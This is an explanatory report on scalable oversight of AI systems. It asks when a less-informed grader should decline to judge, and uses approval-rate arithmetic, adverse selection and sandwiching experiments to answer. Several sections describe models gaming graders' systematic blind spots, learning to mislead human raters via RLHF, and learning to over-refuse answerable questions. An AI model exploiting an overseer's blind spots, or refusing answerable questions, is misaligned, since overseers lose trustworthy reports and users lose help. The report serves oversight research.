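# Which questions a less-informed overseer should decline to judge

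## What does it mean for an overseer to decline a question?

In AI safety research, an overseer is the person or AI model whose judgment determines whether an AI system is rewarded for an output, whether the output counts as correct in a test, or whether anyone acts on it. In experiments on debate between AI systems, the overseer is called the "judge." An overseer declines a question by giving no verdict on it. The question may then be dropped, postponed, or passed to someone better placed to decide.

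The question of when to decline arises because AI systems now produce work that their overseers could not have produced. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines "scalable oversight" as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than us at most of the skills a task requires. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that supervision gets harder as AI systems' advantage over their overseers grows, so they do not plan to rely on human overseers alone. Most work in the field tries to improve the overseer's verdicts, but an overseer can also decline to judge the questions on which the verdict would still be bad.

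### Where a verdict goes

An overseer's verdicts have their most lasting effect in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, something scores them, and the training process adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The scorer can be a program for some tasks, but for the rest it is a person or, very often now, another language model. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model five times on medical questions, with the same written criteria for a good answer, and changed only the AI judge that applied the criteria. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on a medical benchmark. The untrained model had scored 0.257, so the difference between the best and worst judges was about as large as the gain from training with the worst.

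An evaluation leaves the model unchanged and adds each verdict to a tally. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) study AI judges that mark factual answers without an answer key. They worry that a wrong mark looks just like a right one, so whoever reads the tally relies on both.

Another case is reliance, where someone must decide whether to act on an answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) considers a difficult version of this, in which a language model gives a user an argument that the user could not have come up with.

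A bad verdict in an evaluation misstates a score, and a bad decision to rely on an output hurts whoever relied on it. A bad verdict in training changes the AI, which then writes the next batch of outputs. It therefore helps to distinguish the natural distribution, the mix of questions an overseer would ordinarily meet, from the induced distribution, the mix of questions and outputs the overseer meets once an AI has trained against its verdicts. The two can differ enough that an overseer who is usually accurate on the natural distribution does harm on the induced one.

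### A grader who cannot program

Suppose a shop owner asks an AI for a script that merges two customer lists and removes the duplicates. The owner cannot program, but has to approve or reject the script. The owner can read the request, run the script and look at the merged list, but learns nothing from reading the code.

Many people are in this position. "Vibe coding" means describing a program in ordinary language, letting an AI write it, and judging the result mostly by running it. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who do this, split evenly among non-developers, novices and professionals. About 45% of the professionals said they always check the AI's code before using it. The only people who reported never checking were non-developers. Non-developers also agreed more than the others that they sometimes give up on debugging because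 they cannot understand the code. Yet all three groups had similar opinions of the code's quality, including that it can look correct and hide deeper problems. These are self-reports from an online panel, but it is believable that the non-developers know some of the code is bad and have no good way of telling which.

Four things can happen to the customer script.

| | The grader approves | The grader rejects |
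|---|---|---|
| The script is right | The shop gets a working script | The shop loses a working script, perhaps because a harmless warning looked like a failure |
| The script is wrong | A fault gets through: the script deletes one of any two customers who share a name, say | The grader catches the fault |

The bottom left cell needs the most attention. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer approves, and it can be high even when overall accuracy is high too. For example, if 80 of 100 scripts are right, and the grader approves 76 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones, then 84 of the 100 verdicts are correct, but the false positive rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%.

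The grader never sees this table filled in. Researchers can fill it in because they hold a gold label for each case, which is an answer they treat as true in the experiment and hide from the overseer. Gold labels usually come from experts or a mechanical check.

### Ways of declining

In all four cells, the grader says yes or no. The grader could also give no verdict, and the effect then depends on what the verdict is used for. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI judges that score answers against written criteria, gives three rules for an answer on which the judge produced no valid verdict. On a benchmark, the answer counts as an error. When the system is picking the best of several answers, it skips that one. In training, the answer receives no reward. These rules are for a judge that malfunctioned rather than declined, but anyone who lets an overseer decline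 has to write the same kind of rules.

"No reward" needs care, because a reward of zero is usually a punishment. Liu and colleagues train with a common method that compares several outputs to the same prompt. The push that output $i$ gives the model is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ the spread. Say the AI writes eight versions of the customer script. The grader approves four (reward 1), rejects three (reward 0) and cannot tell about the eighth. Enter a zero for the eighth and the average is 0.5, the spread is 0.5, and the push is −1. That is exactly the push from a script the grader rejected. Now enter 4/7 instead, the average of the seven that did get a verdict. The push is 0, and the model learns nothing from the eighth script in either direction. Liu and colleagues do the latter whenever their two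 judges disagree by more than a set fraction of the rating scale, which in one medical run removed about one output in twenty. So an overseer can decline inside training at almost no engineering cost. The hard part is knowing when. Two judges can disagree with each other; a lone grader has to notice their own ignorance.

Postponing a judgment differs from declining to make one, because the overseer still gives a verdict later. The shop owner could wait until the next mailing goes out and see whether customers complain. This works only if the outcome shows up in time and the damage is bearable. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that meets neither condition, in which an overly optimistic safety assessment of a new AI system could lead to its release before anyone finds the mistake.

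The grader can instead pass the case on. Deciding which overseer or method, if any, gets each question is called routing. The customer script could go to a programmer or to a mechanical check, such as a test that gives the script two customers with the same name and counts how many come out. *Vibe coding* (2025), an early paper on the practice, points out that tests and error messages can expose a bad program, while a generated document may need someone to read it line by line.

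AI judges can also route cases. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a stronger judge, whose decision is final. Shah and colleagues want the same arrangement for monitoring AI systems in use, with a cheap monitor escalating the most suspicious or unclear cases. Badshah and colleagues add a step before escalation. Their judge first answers from memory, and if its uncertainty is above a threshold, it searches the web and tries again. If it is still too uncertain, it abstains and flags the case for a human. Their experiments had no human reviewer, so the flagged cases were left out of the automated tally. Escalating a case to human review is the same as dropping it unless there is a reviewer with the right knowledge.

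The last way to decline is to leave the output unused. In Zhang and colleagues' protocol, the user asks the model for details and checks them one at a time. The user accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it by default if the allowed number of checks runs out first. For someone deciding whether to act, rejecting and declining are nearly the same, because the output goes unused either way. In training, however, the same default would penalize every true answer that took too long to verify.

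Earlier work has considered letting an overseer abstain. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) lists a judge who may ignore suspicious or uninformative debates as one possible extension of its model.

### The AI's own "I don't know"

An overseer declining to judge is different from an AI refusing to answer. A separate line of research trains models to abstain when they are unsure. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes one such method, TruthRL, which gives different rewards for correct answers, abstentions and errors. These methods depend on the AI's uncertainty, whereas an overseer's decision to decline depends on the overseer's own. The two differ when the AI knows more than the overseer. For example, the model may be certain and right about the customer script while the shop owner has no idea.

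The two do affect each other, though. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The grader had to accept or reject every answer. An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5, so answering raised the expected score only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. One AI judge, set to be strict, accepted only answers it considered more than 98% likely to be correct. It rejected 11 of the model's 12 correct answers about capitals of former states, including "Rome" for the Roman Republic, which it considered 96% likely to be correct. After training, one of the models said "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, on questions that had not appeared in training. When Yue and Vance blocked that phrase, the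 model answered 94% of the refused questions correctly.

A judge who is 96% sure an answer is right should not punish it. In this set-up, a small doubt led to a rejection, and the model learned to refuse a whole category of questions it could answer. It remains unclear whether a neutral verdict would have prevented this, but the verdicts on those few answers clearly mattered. In a related run with a more lenient grader, Yue and Vance switched the twelve verdicts by hand from all rejected to all accepted, and refusals fell from 90% to 5%.

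### What the overseer lacks

An overseer can know less than the AI in two quite different ways.

In a hidden-information gap, the AI has seen facts or documents that the overseer has not. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) create this gap on purpose in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They give the article that a question is about to the AI systems that argue for an answer, but not to the judge.

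In an ability gap, the overseer and the AI see the same material, but only the AI can work out the answer. Shah and colleagues give the example of a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. The person can see every stone, but that doesn't help them tell how good the move is. The shop owner's trouble with the script is also an ability gap.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) makes the same distinction, using the terms "information asymmetric" and "capability asymmetric". Giving the judge the article closes a hidden-information gap, but only an education would close an ability gap, so results from one setting may not carry over to the other. Experimenters find the hidden-information gap much easier to create, since they only have to withhold a document. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans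 Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied an ability gap instead, pairing a strong model with weaker judges. They had to estimate the size of the gap from general benchmarks, which they admit is a limited measure.

This report often refers to four procedures from this research. In sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, non-experts supervise a model on questions that experts can score afterwards. In Cotra's example, which Bowman and colleagues also use, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model, and clinicians evaluate the results only at the end. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, who picks one. In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge can question it but hears no opponent. In the fourth procedure, the judge sees only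 the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate and consultancy with this last procedure as ways of producing reward labels for a stronger model.

Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker overseer's labels to train a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger model learns the task without the mistakes. The overseer itself stays weak. In a LessWrong post about combining this method with better oversight, Ansh notes that weak labels might still work well if the labeler marks only the cases where they feel very confident, which means declining the rest.

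All four are still mainly research tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

### Three things to ask about a question

Whether an overseer should decline plausibly depends on three properties of the question, and the first is whether anyone can check the answer. Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, and fuzzy if it has no clear criteria and reasonable experts may differ. A fuzzy task can still be easy. Almost everyone can recognize a picture of a bus, though few could write down what makes it one. The dangerous tasks are the ones they call hard to supervise, where human judgment of the output is systematically wrong. Collecting more grades will average out random errors, but it won't correct a systematic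 one, such as always approving scripts that run without an error message.

The next question is what the overseer lacks, since a missing document and a missing skill call for different remedies. How late the outcome arrives also matters. A fault in the customer script will probably show up at the next mailing, but a fault in a backup script may not show up until the shop needs a backup.

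## How can a usually accurate judgment be worse than none?

A grader who judges 84 of 100 scripts correctly can still approve 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Whether the shop is better off with those verdicts depends on how much harm a wrong approval does and how many of the approved scripts are wrong, and the grader's accuracy doesn't determine either. Economists have studied a closely related problem since 1970, with used cars as the example.

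### Lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) tries to explain why a car that has just left the showroom sells for so much less than a new one. After a while, the owner of a car knows whether it is good or a "lemon," American slang for a bad one. Buyers can't tell, so good used cars and lemons sell at the same price. That price is less than a good car is worth, so its owner tends to keep it, while the owner of a lemon is glad to sell. As a result, the used cars for sale are worse on average than the ones people keep, which economists call adverse selection.

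The market can even vanish. In Akerlof's model, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality $x$ is worth $x$ to its owner and $1.5x$ to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. Suppose the price is 1. Only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has quality 0.5 and is worth only 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. If the price drops to 0.75, owners of cars with quality above 0.75 withdraw, and the average car on offer is then worth only 0.56 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price, so nobody sells a car.

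Much of this applies directly to grading. The grader can't see a script's quality, so a right script and a wrong script that looks right earn the same approval and, in training, the same reward, just as good and bad cars sell at the same price. A grader who reasons from a good record on ordinary scripts makes the same mistake as a car buyer who reasons from the cars on the road, most of which run well.

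Akerlof lists some institutions that keep such markets going, including guarantees, brand names and professional licenses. None of them requires the buyer to inspect the car more closely. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and a brand name gives a disappointed buyer a way to retaliate.

### The approval rule

An approval is worth acting on only if enough of the approved outputs are right. Let $p$ be the share of all outputs that are right, $t$ the true positive rate (the share of right outputs that the overseer approves) and $f$ the false positive rate. Then a share $pt$ of all outputs is both right and approved, and a share $(1-p)f$ is wrong and approved. The share of approved outputs that are right is

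$$q = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

Let $b$ be the gain from a right approval and $c$ the loss from a wrong one, and count an unused output as zero. Approving then gains $qb - (1-q)c$ on average, which is positive only if

$$q > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

Suppose 70% of an AI's scripts work and the grader approves 90% of those. A working script saves the shop an hour, and a faulty one leads to five hours of repairs. So $p = 0.7$, $t = 0.9$, $b = 1$ and $c = 5$, and approving scripts saves time overall only if more than 5/6 (83.3%) of the approved scripts work. The table shows the results for 100 scripts at two false positive rates.

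| | $f = 0.2$ | $f = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Right scripts approved | 63 | 63 |
| Wrong scripts approved | 6 | 24 |
| Share of approved scripts that are right | 91.3% | 72.4% |
| Hours gained or lost by approving | +33 | −57 |

Approving scripts is worthwhile at $f = 0.2$, but at $f = 0.8$ the shop should leave them unused. The break-even point is $f = 0.42$. The grader in the right-hand column may be no worse at reading scripts than the one in the left. The AI still gets 30 scripts wrong, but 24 of them now have faults the grader cannot see, up from 6. A jump of this size is realistic. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that one AI grader's false positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the answers got stronger.

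An approval multiplies the odds that a script is right by $t/f$. That factor is 4.5 in the left-hand column but only 1.125 in the right-hand column, where approval raises the chance that a script is right from 70% to 72%. The verdict provides a little information, but far too little for the stakes.

The rule doesn't use accuracy, which can be a very poor guide. Suppose an AI attempts 1,000 very hard problems and gets 20 right. A grader approves all 20, along with 5 of the 980 wrong answers. The grader has judged 995 of the 1,000 answers correctly, but a fifth of the answers it approved are wrong. At the same stakes, where a right approval gains 1 and a wrong one loses 5, the approvals gain 20 and lose 25, so anyone acting on them would have done better without a grader.

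Errors can also lean toward approval from the start. *Verification Mirage* (2026) examines AI models that check their own answers to questions about medical images. The odds of a checking error were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

The rule also covers a system that keeps generating answers until the grader approves one. If the AI gets a question right only 5% of the time and the grader has $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$, the approved answer will be right just 19% of the time. This is pure adverse selection, because the AI generates many wrong answers and some of them look right to the grader, while neither the AI nor the grader has changed.

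Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, used the same formula to predict how people would choose among AI systems of unknown quality. They gave 330 people three kinds of task, including spotting fake hotel reviews. For each question, participants could answer it themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, were right 15% of the time. Some participants also saw an accuracy score for each system, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons.

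When the pool held three lemons, seven of the eight systems with a high score were good. When it held nine, only one of the four high scorers was good. The score's error rates were the same in both pools ($t = 1$, $f = 1/3$); only $p$ differed. Participants who saw the scores mostly used them well, but less well as lemons became more common. Participants without scores used AI too little when most systems were good, and too much when most were lemons.

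### The same grader on different questions

The false positive rate is an average over cases, so it can change when the cases change, even if the grader stays the same. In a 2025 post from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, Geoffrey Irving explains why this matters for AI oversight. He wants an assumption about human judges that is modest enough to be true but strong enough to build on, and his candidate is that a person answers at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions wrongly, though nobody knows which ones. That fraction is undefined until someone specifies whether it is measured on the natural distribution or the induced one.

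Suppose a grader judges 99% of ordinary scripts correctly and is always wrong about the remaining 1%, which fail only when two customers share a name. Someone who tests the grader on 100 ordinary scripts has a better than one in three chance of seeing no mistakes. If 40% of the AI's scripts have this fault after training, the same grader is wrong 40% of the time. At the stakes above, approving scripts has no net benefit once a sixth of the approved scripts have the fault, even if all the others are perfect.

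A grader's record on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence of how the grader will do against a trained AI. Irving notes that the induced distribution can at least be observed by looking at what the trained AI produces. An evaluator could have experts mark a sample of those outputs. A commenter on the post objected that many of the questions people most want a human to judge have no source of true answers to compare against. One reply was that larger teams of experts with more time can get closer to the truth, which would help estimate $\varepsilon$. That seems right, but it is expensive and works only where more effort improves the answer. The post also proposes a debate protocol meant to tolerate a small fraction of errors in unknown places.

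### When training changes the outputs

The comparison with used cars fits less well here, because Akerlof's sellers decide whether to offer a car but don't rebuild it. Insurers distinguish adverse selection, where the people most likely to claim are the keenest to buy a policy, from moral hazard, where people take less care because they are insured. Training is closer to moral hazard, since the grading changes what the AI produces. It is also a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim for it.

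Another difference is that owners withdraw good cars from Akerlof's market because the price is too low, whereas right answers become less common only if some wrong answers get more reward, or get the same reward more easily.

One of Akerlof's examples is closer to training. Buyers of rice in Indian bazaars had to pick out stones that someone had deliberately added and that matched the grains in color and shape. Stones of a different color or shape would have been easy to spot.

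### Random and systematic errors

If a grader approves right answers more often than wrong ones, it would seem that training must still push the AI in the right direction. When the errors are random, it does. A random error is one that depends on nothing about the output except whether it is right, as if the grader sometimes flipped a coin. Right outputs then earn an average reward of $t$ and wrong ones $f$. In the training method described earlier, which compares several outputs to the same prompt, the average push on right outputs exceeds the average push on wrong ones by

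$$\frac{t - f}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is again the spread of rewards in the group. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that in a simplified model of training the sign of $t - f$ decides the outcome. If it is positive, wrong outputs die out, though more slowly when the difference is small. If it is negative, they take over. Rad and colleagues then trained a small model to write Python programs with artificial noise in the rewards, and found the switch at zero, as predicted.

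So a grader with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.8$, whose approvals nobody should act on, could still train a model if the errors were random. In a study by Gupta and Joshi, one model rose from 5% to 72% on a mathematics benchmark even though the verdicts on 40% of the questions had been reversed. With no reversals it reached 76%. Another model in the study collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

An AI can learn to exploit a systematic error, unlike a random one, because the error depends on some property of the output that the AI can learn to produce, such as a format, a phrase or a type of fault. Suppose an AI writes 100 scripts. Of these, 70 are right, 24 have a fault that the grader always catches, and 6 silently delete one of any two customers who share a name, which the grader never catches. The grader also rejects a tenth of the right scripts because they print harmless warnings, so $t = 0.9$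 and $f = 0.2$, as before.

A crude form of training could make each kind of script more or less common in proportion to how often the grader approves it. After one round, the visible faults are gone and 91% of the scripts are right. From then on, the grader approves right scripts 90% of the time and the silent fault every time, so the silent fault becomes more common each round. After ten rounds, 80% of the scripts are right, too few to make relying on the grader's approval worthwhile. After 24 rounds, fewer than half are right, and the grader approves almost everything. The difference $t - f$ starts at 0.7 and turns negative after the first round, because the grader cannot catch any of the wrong scripts that remain.

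Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this kind of effect with real models. They trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, starting with a perfect checker and adding one chosen flaw at a time. Random errors slowed learning but made little difference to the models' final performance. When the checker also accepted answers that were close but wrong, its false positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 training steps, and the models stopped improving.

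Other checkers approved any output that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly," the models mostly put it before a correct calculation, and their accuracy leveled off below what they reached with a perfect checker. When it was "python," they began writing imitation Python code with made-up results, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended on how common the rewarded habit was at the start and whether it tended to accompany right or wrong answers.

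A checker's initial error rate did not predict how much it harmed the models trained with it. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse models. This weakens the case for approving a grader for use in training based on its accuracy beforehand.

Still, a grader's errors do not always become more common as a model trains. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the harm depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the model can find the error and reproduce it. In one study, weak programming tests approved some wrong programs, but those approvals did not become more common over 800 training steps, and accuracy on new problems did not suffer. In another case, an AI judge favored phrases that sound like the start of an argument, and 94% of the trained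 model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the same family, Qwen, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

Adding graders therefore helps only as far as their errors are independent. If each grader is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of 25 graders will be right about 98% of the time. But AI judges share many of their mistakes, and Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading AI judges together are worth about two independent votes. Irving points out that repeating a question can overcome noise, but getting around a systematic error requires asking different questions.

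### No intent to deceive

The merchant who put stones in the rice had to choose stones that matched it, but nobody made such a choice in the example of the silent fault. The AI had not detected the fault in its script and had no information about what the grader could see. It wrote several kinds of script, and training kept the ones the grader approved.

Bowkis and colleagues make this argument about AI-written safety research. Even if the AI doesn't deliberately sabotage the work, they expect its errors to be concentrated where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Human researchers also want their reviewers' approval, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that training optimizes AI work for approval more strongly.

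They add that some AI mistakes will be hard to catch because people don't make them. For instance, an AI might name a scheming test "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model taking it. A reviewer could easily fix this, but might never think to look for it.

An AI that is honest only in the sense of having no plan to mislead would therefore not solve the problem. An AI with such a plan could make the problem worse by searching for the grader's blind spots instead of finding them by chance.

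### Leaving it to someone who knows

If approving can do harm, perhaps the overseer should let a better-informed party decide. Research on elections supports this under certain conditions. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed in *The Swing Voter's Curse* (1996) that a voter who knows little can do better by abstaining, even if voting takes no effort or money and the voter favors one candidate.

In their example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative. All of them prefer the alternative if it is cheap to implement and the status quo if it is expensive. Uninformed voters think there is a 90% chance that it is expensive. At least one voter knows the true cost, but nobody knows how many do.

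If all the other uninformed voters abstain, an uninformed voter who votes for the status quo will either make no difference or do harm. The vote can change the result only if there is exactly one informed voter and that person votes the other way. The 90% estimate favoring the status quo is sound, but it doesn't help, because the vote matters only in the cases where the estimate is wrong.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer took the idea from auctions. A company that wins an oil lease by bidding its honest estimate has probably paid too much, because everyone else's estimate was lower. Bidders and voters should both ask what must be true for their bid or vote to decide the outcome. Graders can do the same. If a system generates a hundred answers and keeps the one a grader scored highest, the grader probably overrated that answer.

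The result has held up well. Bahar Leventoglu discovered an error in the original proof, and Fey and Kim (2000) repaired it in a comment also titled *The Swing Voter's Curse*. In the first laboratory test, reported in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, people behaved much as the theory predicts.

But the argument assumes that the informed voters want what the uninformed voter wants. *The Swing Voter's Curse with Adversarial Preferences* (Kim and Fey, 2005) drops that assumption. In its model, some voters want the candidate who fits the facts and others want the one who doesn't. An uninformed voter in the larger group who is torn between the candidates should still abstain, because informed allies probably outnumber informed opponents, but one in the smaller group should vote. A candidate can also win even though nearly two-thirds of the voters would have preferred the other one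 if they had known the facts.

Suppose an overseer is 90% likely to be right about a yes-or-no question and could instead leave the decision to an AI that knows the answer. The AI shares the overseer's aims with probability $a$ and otherwise picks the wrong answer. Deferring gives the right answer with probability $a$, so it is better only if $a$ is above 0.9. An overseer with no idea of the answer should defer whenever $a$ is above 0.5.

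For an AI trained on the overseer's verdicts, $a$ will vary from question to question. Training favors true answers on questions the overseer can judge well, but the overseer has little need to defer on those. On questions the overseer judges badly, nothing in the training favored a true answer over one that merely looks true, so the case for deferring to the AI is weakest where the overseer would most like to defer.

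The case for abstaining is much stronger when the decision passes to another overseer than when it passes to the AI. A shop owner who hands the customer script to the shop's own programmer is roughly like Feddersen and Pesendorfer's uninformed voter, since the programmer knows more and wants the same thing. If the owner instead gives no verdict and lets the script run on the customer list, the owner has left the decision to the AI.

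## How well do non-experts grade answers they could not produce?

Applying the approval rule requires knowing the overseer's false positive rate, and when the overseer knows less than the AI, only someone better informed can measure it. Sandwiching experiments make that measurement possible. Ajeya Cotra proposed them in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), when GPT-3 was the best-known language model.

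Cotra wanted to study tasks that have no automatic score, such as giving health advice, rather than Go, where the game ends in a win or a loss and nobody has to judge a program's moves. GPT-3 contained far more information about illness than most people know, yet its answers tended to read like those of a random internet user.

One commenter on the post predicted that training on human ratings would mostly produce things that look good to supervisors "without actually being good." Cotra agreed that this was a major problem. Another commenter suggested that an easy way to create a non-expert is to give someone who could do the task too little time to do it. Later experiments used this method and tested the prediction.

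### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment in 2022, with two sets of multiple-choice questions. The first, MMLU, contains exam questions from high-school to professional level. The second, QuALITY, contains questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. The stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes.

A data-labeling company supplied five people for each set. They answered 100 questions while chatting with an AI assistant and another 100 with no help. A participant who chose the assistant's answer was in effect approving it, although the experimenters did not ask participants to grade anything.

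| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY (5 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the assistant beat the model's best score by about ten points on both sets. The result is encouraging but rests on eight people. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group of five for scoring too well unaided (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY), since someone who outperforms the model can't stand in for a non-expert. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer wouldn't. That probably made little difference, because their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points between the first and second halves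 of the assisted questions.

Their confidence is more worrying. It averaged 54% on MMLU without the assistant and 80% with it. The four assisted participants' combined vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 questions, and 19% of those answers were wrong. If the group had declined the other 16 questions, its accuracy would have risen only from 78% to 81%. Bowman and colleagues sometimes saw participants accept plausible-sounding false claims because they could not check them.

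### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, examined the transcripts to find the source of the gain. Participants had said that it helped to cross-examine the model, for example by resetting the conversation and asking about each option separately. On MMLU, however, accuracy was lower in longer conversations. According to the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and accuracy was highest when they sent none.

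Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. The transcripts don't prove this, because people ask more about hard questions and would get more of those wrong however well they asked. But arithmetic shows that deferring could have produced the whole gain.

Suppose a person knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest. Unaided accuracy is then $k + (1-k)/4$, so a score of 57.2% means that $k$ is about 0.43. Now let the person copy the model on the other questions, and let the model be right on those at its usual rate $m = 0.572$. Accuracy becomes

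$$k + (1-k)m = 0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 0.756.$$

The participants scored 75.4%. The close match is partly luck. Questions that people can answer are probably easier for the model too, which would lower the figure. Participants could also get better answers from the model than it gives to a single direct question, which would raise the figure. Even so, a person and the model together can score 18 points higher than either alone without the person noticing any of the model's errors.

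When the person doesn't know the answer to a question, this strategy approves every answer, right or wrong, so approval doesn't indicate whether an answer is correct. The pair's gain over the model alone also shrinks as models improve, and disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

An overseer who works this way already knows which questions to decline. The person in the example has grounds to judge 43 questions in 100 and should decline the other 57, because recording approvals on those would make deference look like oversight.

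In the QuALITY transcripts, by contrast, Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation and its success, and nobody could have known in advance what happened in the stories. Participants described asking the assistant for a quotation and then searching the story for it, which is a real check that requires only the ability to read.

### Two larger studies

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies on subjects their participants were unlikely to know: contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers.

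In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each and could question GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, about them. They spent a median of seven minutes per question. The researchers had recorded the model's answers beforehand and arranged for three of each person's four to be right. Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterward. They would have scored 75% by copying the recorded answers.

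Based on a rough calculation from the published figures, each person saw one question that the model had got wrong, and about 72 of the 192 people answered it correctly.

| | Model's recorded answer was right | Model's recorded answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant ended up right | about 473 | 72 |
| Participant ended up wrong or undecided | about 103 | 120 |

The participants corrected 72 of the model's errors but lost about 103 of its right answers. If none of them finished exactly undecided, the model's answer was right about 80% of the time when they agreed with it, compared with 75% overall, a small gain for seven minutes of questioning. In 20 of the 72 corrected cases, the model had given the right answer when the participant asked. In 40 others, the participant caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both.

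Half the participants also read arguments for both answers, which seemed to help when the model was wrong but did not significantly improve accuracy overall.

The second study gave people far more time. It recruited 106 freelancers in Britain, who answered 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 each. For each question, they first gave their own estimate, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew the AI was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to look into. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. Participants with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%.

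On average, people's confidence in the AI's answer rose when they read it and rose again after 20 minutes of research. It rose at both points even when the answer was wrong, though by less.

The participants' notes suggest why. Many took it as a good sign when they found nothing that contradicted the AI. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." But finding no contradiction supports an answer only if the searcher would have recognized one, and a person with no legal training may not recognize the exception that decides a case. The AI-written questions offered limited help. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggested lines of research were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

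Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Anyone who copied GPT-4 throughout would have scored exactly 75%, so the tight cluster around 74% in the main study looks a lot like deference. Seeing the AI's answer may have pulled both good and bad researchers toward the AI's score, though ten people are too few to be sure.

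Deferring to the model would have scored as well as 20 minutes of research, so it was a sensible choice for someone who only wanted to be right. But it is useless for grading, because a grader who accepts whatever answer the model gives rewards every answer to the question equally, and the model learns nothing from that. If the grader defers more readily to well-argued answers, training rewards the model for arguing well.

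### A model trained to please its graders

The models in these studies stayed fixed. Some had earlier been trained on other people's ratings, but none were trained on the participants' verdicts, so training had not favored errors that these participants in particular would miss.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people grade answers from two small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the model's answers are usually scored by a "reward model" that has learned to predict people's ratings.

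One model answered QuALITY questions, now with two options each, and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five graders, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to read the passage and the argument and judge the answer. The other model wrote programs for problems from the APPS benchmark. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

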